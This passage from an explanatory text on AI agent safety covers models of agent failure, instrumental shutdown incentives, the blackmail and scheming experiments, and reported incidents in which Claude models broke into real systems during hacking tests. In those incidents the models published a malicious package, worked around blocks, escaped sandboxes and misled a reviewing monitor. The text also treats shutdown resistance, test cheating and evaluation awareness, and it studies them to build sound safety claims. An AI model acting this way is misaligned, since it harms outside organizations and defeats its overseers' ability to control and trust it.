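Drift concerns changes within a run. One can also compare runs of the same task and ask whether the agent keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. For a coding task with $T$ tests and $R$ runs, let $y_{r,j}$ be 1 if test $j$ passes in run $r$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar y_j$ be the share of runs in which test $j$ passes. Then

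$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,\,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_j (1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,\,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence. Suppose the coding agent attempts the date bug ten times, starting from the same files, and all 40 tests are correct. Here are three ways it could go:

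| Failures in the ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leap-year test fails every time | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% |
| The leap-year test fails in six runs | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 40% |
| One test fails in each run, a different one each time | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 90% |

The agents in the first and last rows fail equally often. But the first agent has probably got the leap-year rule wrong, or is following its own rule, so running it again won't help. The last agent makes slips, so a second attempt will usually fix a given failure.

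Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini 30 times on each of 500 real programming tasks, and also gave models science and safety questions. Variance between runs made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split each task's runs into shorter and longer ones, the two groups had similar scores, but variance made up a much larger share of the errors in the longer runs. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

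In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum writer RobertM objects that this notion of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary one. A model that made almost no errors could get a very high incoherence score if those few errors were scattered, though it would hardly be a hot mess. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure was meant to capture only the kind of errors a model makes, not their number. It still seems to him much better to have a system whose rare failures don't all point the same way. Another reply defending the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the study had measured only consistency across samples.

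The arithmetic supports RobertM on this point. For a single test that passes in a share $p$ of runs, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is $p$. Suppose the coding agent repairs the function in nine runs and special-cases the tests in the tenth, and the only check is whether all dates are correct. Its error-incoherence is 90%, yet in the tenth run it may have spent 30 calls working steadily to get 40 tests to pass. An agent can therefore vary greatly between runs and still pursue a wrong goal consistently within one of them.

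The finding about length is stronger, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it extremely robust, but its cause is uncertain. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the questions themselves may cause it. A long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, so longer reasoning would lead to more varied errors whichever model was answering. That explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than programming, where extra actions also produce new test results that could help the model correct a mistake.

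A developer with ten runs of the coding agent can learn more from them than a single percentage shows. She can first list which tests fail in each run to distinguish a wrong leap-year rule from scattered mistakes. Then she can read the failed runs and check whether the edits within each one work towards the same wrong result.

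## Predicting unsafe behaviour from the description

Suppose the coding agent is working on the date bug when its test tool fails because the company's test server is down. While looking for the cause, the agent reads a settings file that contains the password to the live server, which holds the customers' real appointments. The agent could run the tests there, though this might corrupt the appointments, and nobody has told it not to. The developer has never seen the agent in this situation, so she has to predict what it will do from a general description of the agent.

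If the agent maximizes the number of passing tests, it will use the password whenever that is the surest way to pass them, and look for another way in if she changes it. If it is an imitator or a trained character, it will act like the kind of programmer it plays, and so will probably write to her. If it pursues goals inconsistently, it may do either, depending on details such as the wording of the last error message, and it may never detect that the server is live.

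| | Maximizer of a fixed measure | Imitator or trained character | Inconsistent pursuer of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | It ranks outcomes by one stable standard and is good at finding ways to score | Its behaviour stays close to that of the people or the character it learned from | It pursues whichever goal the context brings up, and habit and recent actions also steer it |
| Predicted failures | Exploiting gaps in the measure, resisting interruption, gathering resources | Human kinds of misconduct, or playing a villain when the text suggests one | Reckless steps, neglected evidence, accidents that are hard to repeat |
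| Favoured safeguard | A better measure, or an agent that is uncertain about its measure | Training on good conduct and the reasons for it | Narrow permissions, isolation and monitoring |
| What would count against it | It passes up an easy gain, or gives up at a small obstacle | It does things for reward that no such person or character would do | It works around every obstacle towards the same end, in many settings |

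### From goals to instrumental goals

The best-known argument for expecting danger from a maximizer comes from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take special care, will resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources. Nobody programmed it to do these things, but they all help it win at chess. These are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with many other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed self-preservation, protection of one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as instrumental goals.

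The argument does not depend on the agent wanting to survive. Suppose the coding agent repairs the bug in 90% of the runs that nobody interrupts, and the developer stops 5% of runs at random. Its expected score is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ repairs per run. Disabling the stop command would raise this to 0.9, a gain of 0.045. An agent that cares only about completed repairs will therefore disable the command if doing so loses fewer repairs than it gains.

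Russell blames the fixed objective. He compares it to a wish granted by a genie, where people use their third wish to undo the first two. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, because such a machine has a reason to accept correction. Suppose that in the runs the developer would choose to stop, the agent's edit is harmful 80% of the time, with a value of −2, and good 20% of the time, with a value of 1. Going on is then worth

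$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1.4$$

while stopping is worth 0. An agent that understands this will leave the stop command alone. Clark accepts the point and limits his own argument to agents that treat their objective as settled and see no corrective value in being overruled. For those agents, he argues, even a benevolent goal is not enough. An agent that aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy people, but it may still make them less likely to use their power to stop it, for instance by becoming indispensable.

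A 2021 theorem by Turner and others, which Clark cites, supports part of this. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state and staying on leads to a choice of three. If we draw the values of all four states independently from the same distribution, the best state requires staying on three times out of four. But "most" here means most possible goals, and training does not draw goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires produce only biases in an agent's choices, and do not make it more likely than not that the agent will promote its own survival.

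Clark replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, early shutdown lowers the score however one draws the goals. He concedes that this gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. For a coding agent doing a ten-minute repair, the incentive to stay on may be tiny, and it disappears once the repair is done.

### Do consistency theorems make agents maximizers?

These predictions assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Many writers on AI safety have defended this assumption by citing theorems that they say show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own preferences. They add that advanced agents will not make such mistakes. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem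 links the four axioms to a utility function but does not address losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can exploit certain agents, concern losses but restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

The assumption that an agent's preferences are complete is the weak point, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If the coding agent is indifferent between repairing the function and asking the developer, any small improvement to the repair, such as a helpful comment in the code, will make it prefer the repair. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, it will still have no preference after the comment is added, much as an extra dollar might not settle a choice between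 a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with such gaps.

Someone could try to exploit the gap by offering the agent a series of swaps. Let $A$ be the repair with the comment, $A^-$ the same repair without it, and $B$ the question to the developer. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. It might swap $A$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A^-$, ending with something worse than it had. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps, and it can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

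A language-model agent may not meet these conditions. The rule requires the agent to remember the options it rejected, so if the harness drops plan $A$ from its summary, the agent can't follow the rule. It might then sometimes end up with $A^-$ and lose a comment, but it would still not be a maximizer.

Some critics answer that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should include any theorem that derives a utility function from sensible-looking conditions. They may be right about the term, but that doesn't strengthen the case for completeness. A better reply is that agents that waste opportunities face pressure to stop, from their developers or from their own reflection. Katja Grace claims "a force for goal-directed behavior" in the title of a post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, while Rohin Shah denies in the title of another that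 coherence arguments entail such behaviour. Both can be right, because the force may be too weak to guarantee the behaviour. Its strength in language models depends on how they are trained, so no theorem can establish it.

Incomplete preferences might be useful. Clark notes that his argument doesn't cover agents that have them, and that Thornley proposes deliberately giving agents such preferences so that they accept shutdown.

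### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator is by assumption a good one.

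Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss involve one part of the system taking over the whole. For example, predicting people well may require deciding what to think about, and the part that makes those decisions might have accurate prediction as its goal. It could then seize the world's computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting a computation. A model of the world in which its choices affect only that computation is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, and fits its experience equally well. The part would therefore have no reason to expect that it could seize anything. They add that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, which gives little reason to gather power.

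This is a good argument about extinction, but it is much less reassuring about ordinary harm, because people lie, blackmail and cut corners. If one programmer in 10,000 would use the live server's password without asking, a perfect imitator will do so in about 100 of every million sessions. The text that language models learn from also includes fiction about murderous computers, so a model can predict that text well without imitating people well.

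Reward training weakens the argument further. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy in theory is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose using the password has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the starting model and earns a reward 1 point higher than everything else. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to about 3 in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes 69%. The starting model's good manners are little protection if the reward is strong enough. Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise, since they defend only systems that learn by imitation and say that other kinds of AI are a reason to worry.

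### Accidents without a stable goal

An agent can do serious harm without having a lasting goal. It may act purposefully when it takes a harmful step, then pursue something else in the next session. This can happen when the agent has a powerful tool, the step looks like progress, and nothing stops the agent from taking it. As with unlucky tokens, a small risk at each tool call adds up over a long session.

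Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models for this kind of harm in *The Shadow Self*, using scenarios with no malicious request and no broken equipment. In their illustration, an AI system is summarizing patient records for an overwhelmed hospital while another ambulance is on its way. It proposes sending the records to an outside service to speed up the work. Time pressure and an available tool are enough to explain this proposal without assuming that the system has a lasting aim of leaking data.

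Chen and colleagues found such misconduct in many kinds of models. The persona in the prompt and whether the scenario was presented as real or fictional strongly affected the rates, while the sampling settings mattered little. The persona's influence is what one would expect from a trained character. The small effect of sampling suggests that these failures are systematic and not just unlucky samples. The evidence is limited because language models wrote the scenarios and judged most of the answers, though people checked some of the judgements. In the hospital prompt, the system is also asked what it "could" do, which invites suggestions it might not carry out.

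The descriptions' predictions differ most clearly once someone blocks the harmful step. A maximizer looks for another way to reach the same goal, while an agent that caused harm by mistake has no particular reason to try again.

### The blackmail experiments and their successors

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models acted as agents inside fictional companies. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that in some scenarios models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The argument from instrumental goals predicts this behaviour. But an AI that discovers a secret about the person who is about to shut it down is also a familiar story, and a good predictor of text might continue that story with blackmail.

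*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, later reran both scenarios but found no harmful actions for the method to reduce. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers ended without a decision because they hit a length limit partway through a refusal. The study concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios, since developers have had time to prepare for these.

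Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma cut its rate of agentic misalignment to zero. According to *Anthropic finds answer*, a report by the German technology news site heise, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets full marks on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, and examples that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better than examples of the behaviour alone.

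This is some of the best evidence for the trained character. Advising someone in a chat is quite different from acting under threat with tools, so the improvement seems to have come from a change in the character's general outlook. However, a model that recognizes it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) could behave well in a famous test regardless of what it would do elsewhere.

Models still fail in newer scenarios. Lynch and colleagues report models that sabotage code, assist fraud, mislabel data and coach whistleblowers. No single measure that an agent might maximize obviously explains both helping with fraud and helping to expose wrongdoing, although these may be the actions of different models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines agents whose company's interests conflict with the law, and reports that some explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. These agents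 serve their employer and need not be trying to preserve themselves. Both an overly loyal character and a maximizer of the company's profits would behave this way.

*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the goal itself and measured scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, in four older models. When the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal, the rate of scheming rose sharply, to between 74% for o1 and 81% for Qwen3-8B. This is evidence against the idea that these models carry a dangerous fixed goal from one task to the next. It also means that a harness can turn a fairly harmless model into something like a maximizer for a session just by supplying a goal. *SchemeArena* warns that more goal-directed models might scheme in response to much weaker cues.

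### Resistance to shutdown in tests

In another kind of test, an agent learns during a task that someone is about to turn it off, and some agents interfere with the shutdown. Some people interpret this as self-preservation. Others point out that the agent has instructions to finish the task, which the shutdown would prevent, and that nobody has told it whether the task or the shutdown takes priority.

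A tester can separate the explanations by varying the instructions and the amount of work left. Suppose the developer announces a shutdown at different points in the coding agent's session:

| Explanation | Work remains, no priority stated | Work remains, shutdown has stated priority | Work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Sometimes resists | Complies | Complies |
| Completing the task above all else | Resists | Resists | Complies |
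| Valuing its own operation | Resists | Resists | Resists |

An agent of the middle kind preserves itself only as a means to its other goals, which is all that the argument from instrumental goals predicts. Even a result that fits the first row is not entirely reassuring, because developers often write ambiguous instructions. An agent could also comply in all three columns because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Clark thinks a settled agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but still calls it an open question whether today's leading models internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

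### Models that entered real systems

Some evidence now comes from real harm. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a long assessment of the models' behaviour. These cases are separate from two other incidents. One occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The other was the July attack on the company Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents, which Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) also traces to an attempt to get past an evaluation.

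In each of the four incidents, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret called the "flag". The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To get an account, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually got the account and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. These were probably all security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that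 company's live database. The run took 1,881 actions.

When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a program that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with simple variations. This persistence looks like maximization. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, generally stopped attacking after a block. An unreleased research model rarely tried to continue, but the program blocked few of its actions.

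The other incidents fit a relentless maximizer less well. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. It went looking for other machines only after the first attempt to abandon the task failed. The research model had also lost its target. In replays that allowed it to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering the loss.

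Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on what it was told about permission. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorized to enter the company's system. Adding a business record that made the company look more real had no effect on its behaviour. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A character that respects permission but rarely considers it would behave this way, but so might a maximizer that took the notice as evidence that the flag was elsewhere.

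Training visibly influenced the character. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that reward accepting failure when there is a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released model scored 4.1. Reward hacking seems to have the opposite effect. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight released models attacked, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that reward training can undo much of the safety gained from imitation.

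### Would a rational agent have used the evidence?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures were 66% and 31% for the research model, which had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real.

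These gaps somewhat overstate the error. The copies did not have the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, and they were answering a direct question. The model also had some reason to expect a simulation, since many of its training environments had been simulations. But a rational agent revises such expectations. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that the internet is real, and then sees five independent results, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds become

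$$\frac{5}{95} \times 3^5 \approx 12.8$$

which is a probability of about 93%. The model could object that a perfect replica of the internet would produce the same results. That is true, but someone would have to build such a replica for a hacking exercise, and this should be improbable from the start.

How the agent should act on this probability depends on its performance measure. If the flag is worth 1 point and harming a real company loses 100 points, then going ahead is worth at most $1 - 100p$, where $p$ is the probability that the company is real, so the agent should stop if $p$ is above 1%. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. Under this measure, it should have stopped on either estimate, so it didn't need to read the evidence correctly to make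 the right choice.

If an agent values only capturing the flag, harm doesn't affect its choice, but evidence about whether its surroundings are real can still be useful. A real company's database will not contain a fictional company's secret, so Opus 4.7 and the research model wasted effort by attacking real companies, even if only the flag mattered. Mythos 5's plan might have worked whether its surroundings were real or simulated. It wrote five times that its next step would work in either case, but never while it was considering a harmful action.

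Anthropic's replays suggest that false belief was only part of the problem. When stronger signs that the target was real were added at the point where Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload it. A maximizer that gave very little weight to harming others would behave roughly like this, going ahead until it was nearly certain that the target was real.

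But a fixed measure does not explain why timing mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed. The reminder contained the same information in both cases, so a rational agent would have given it much the same weight. Anthropic also found this "momentum effect" in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The effect resembles the drift that other researchers found in simulated investment funds, and it is the best evidence in these cases for describing the agent as an inconsistent pursuer of goals.

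Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Its later simulations support a weaker conclusion about how common the behaviour is. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a similar exercise, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of those runs the model had written, correctly this time, that something about the situation was fake.

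The models' reasoning could also mislead a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews records of agents' work for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the research model's attack, which the monitor detected only because that model had written about the harm. A developer monitoring the coding agent would therefore benefit from having the monitor check each session with and without the agent's reasoning.

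## Writing a safety claim that tests can support

The developer now wants the coding agent to work through bug reports overnight, with nobody watching. She can test whether a particular version of it changes a test file without permission in more than one session in a thousand. She can't test whether "the agent is safe", because that doesn't specify which agent, what it is doing, or whose standard of safety applies.

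### The parts of the claim

A testable claim specifies the model and harness versions, the tools and permissions, the measure, and who scores it. It also specifies the range of inputs, the tests, a bound, and what would void the claim.

A model's name is often too vague for a safety claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a failure rate for one may not hold for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions states which of the two each test used, and that the tests ran on the final snapshot unless otherwise specified.

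A model's permissions determine what harm a failure can cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests, so the same model would now have fewer ways to do harm in them.

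The measure needs a denominator as well as a definition. In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which it did in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in $0.36 \times 0.45$, or about 16%, of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% is the better estimate of how often an agent escapes undetected when it tries, and the 16% of how often it does so when asked. Neither estimates how often an agent would escape without being asked.

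Whoever scores the runs also has to find the failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs for break-ins and missed one of the four incidents because it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Reviewers can also dismiss a failure that has been flagged. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer peralice describes at first dismissing a grader's reports of cheating because the model's account of its solutions was convincing. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account didn't match the numbers in the code.

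It is best to fix the bound before running the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents of new models, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that readers of Anthropic's biological risk assessment can't tell how high a score would have crossed the company's threshold.

For the coding agent, the finished claim could read:

> With model release M, harness release H and the current standing instructions, the coding agent changes a test file without permission in at most 0.1% of sessions, at 95% confidence. It can read files, edit files and run tests, and has no internet access and no password to the live server. The claim covers bug reports like those the company received in the past two years, in sessions of up to 30 model calls. The evidence is 3,000 runs without a failure, each on a different report drawn at random. A program that the agent cannot alter recorded every change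 to the test files. The claim is void if the model, harness, prompt, tools or permissions change, if sessions run longer, if new kinds of report come in, or if there are five failures in the first 1,000 real sessions.

One failure in 1,000 sessions of real use would be consistent with this claim, since a 0.1% failure rate produces one on average. Five would be strong evidence against it, because at that rate five or more would occur less than 0.4% of the time.

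### What 3,000 clean runs show

If the agent fails with probability $p$ on the tested kind of input, $n$ independent runs will all be clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 3{,}000$, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would produce no failures. This is slightly different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on how likely failures seemed before the tests.

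| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

So the coding agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still change test files in up to 1,000 of a million sessions. That rate may be acceptable for test files, which the developer can restore, but not for customers' appointments. Ruling out rare disasters by testing alone also takes a lot of agent time. At ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours and 3 million take 57 years, though many can run at once.

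A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the developer then rewrites the prompt, reruns the failed case successfully and claims 0.1% again, she is combining results from two different agents. To support that claim for the new prompt, she needs to do another 3,000 runs with it.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose she had only 100 bug reports and ran each 30 times. If failures depend mostly on the report, she learns little more from 30 runs of one report than from the first, so she has closer to 100 observations and the bound is about 3%. Repeated runs still help her find failures that depend on the random draw, but they don't replace varied inputs.

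Undetected failures loosen the bound too. If the recording program catches only 80% of changes to the test files, the bound becomes $0.1\% / 0.8 = 0.125\%$. If it never catches some kind of change, such as one made through a linked folder, the runs provide no bound for that kind.

### Why the bound does not carry over

The agent function gives a separate probability of failure for every history $h$. Write this probability as $F(h)$, and let $D(h)$ be the share of tests with that history. The tests then put a bound on a weighted average:

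$$\sum_h D(h)\,F(h) \leq 0.1\%$$

A history that never occurs in the tests has a weight of zero, so its failure rate could be 100% without affecting this average. Suppose the test server worked in all 3,000 runs but is down in 1% of real sessions. If the agent always fails in those sessions, its overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.1\%$$

which is eleven times the bound. An average can also hide trouble among the inputs that do occur. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated almost never in most environments, and two environments accounted for most of an average of about 10%. If only 30 of the developer's 3,000 bug reports concern time zones, clean runs on those 30 support a bound of only 9.5% for time-zone bugs.

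A new tool changes every session, even those that don't use it, because its description enters the context on every call. If the developer adds web search, the agent also starts reading pages that strangers wrote. Some of these pages may contain instructions, and none of the original runs included such a page.

Longer sessions give the agent more chances to fail. If the risk per call stays the same, a 0.1% bound on the risk of failure over 30 calls becomes about 1% over 300. But the risk per call may well rise, because in a long session the harness starts replacing old text with summaries, and a summary can omit the instruction to leave the tests alone.

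Changing a prompt can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, new instructions alone nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating, and a bad edit could presumably have the opposite effect. Correcting a spelling mistake will usually change little, so the old runs are still some evidence about the new agent. The formula doesn't cover how much evidence they provide, so that is a matter of judgement.

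Replacing the model can change the failure rate just as much. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is weak evidence of a real difference, because reliably detecting one that small would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model. The 3.1% figure also doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary coding, because Anthropic chose a sandbox with weaknesses to exploit. Newer models don't always behave better. In the same *System Card* for the previous versions, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

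### When the agent recognizes the test

If the agent can recognize that it is being tested, it can behave differently than it would in real use, even if the tests cover every kind of bug report. The definition of an agent function doesn't rule this out. The agent may not be trying to deceive anyone, since training may have made it more careful in contexts that contain signs of a grader.

Recognition is now common. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a result it published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose the same were true of the coding agent, and that its behaviour when it suspects a test were no guide to its behaviour otherwise. Only 4% of the 3,000 clean runs, or 120, would then be evidence about sessions in which it suspects nothing. The bound for those sessions would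 be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 2.5\%$$

which is 25 times looser than 0.1%. This is a pessimistic calculation. Considering the possibility of a test is different from believing in it, and a model may believe it is in a test without acting any differently. The writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model evaluation-invariant to the extent that it behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. An evaluation-invariant agent could recognize all 3,000 tests without loosening the bound.

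Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to see whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This figure and AISI's 96% measure different things, so they don't conflict. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For example, a model that suspects a test might flag a suspicious request, or it might cheat because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

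In one direct experiment, peralice added a line to the start of a prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the line works by making a test more obvious, an obvious test would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five in this environment. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment that was already an obvious trap. The coding agent's developer could run the same bug reports with and without signs of a test, such as a folder named "benchmark".

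This kind of comparison needs far fewer runs when the failure is common. About 50 runs of each version would usually be enough to distinguish a 7% failure rate from a 34% one. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.5%, also about a fivefold difference, would take about 3,000 runs of each. The developer might therefore measure a milder and more common fault, such as the agent reporting a check it never ran, and treat a large difference in its rate between versions as a reason to distrust the clean results on test files.

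Without such comparisons, an improvement in test results could reflect either better training or awareness of being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the hacking exercise, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on which of the two was the reason.

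Misconduct in a recognizable test is more informative than good conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the belief that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So if the coding agent changes a test file and says that this is surely an exercise, the run still counts as a failure.

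Testers can also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. AISI has built a tool that does this by simulating realistic deployment environments. In work on long-running models, OpenAI replayed real internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. The developer could replay her own past sessions on a copy of the project, which would also bring the test inputs closer to real ones. However, replaying known failures gives evidence about those failures, not a failure rate for sessions in general.

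### How developers word their claims

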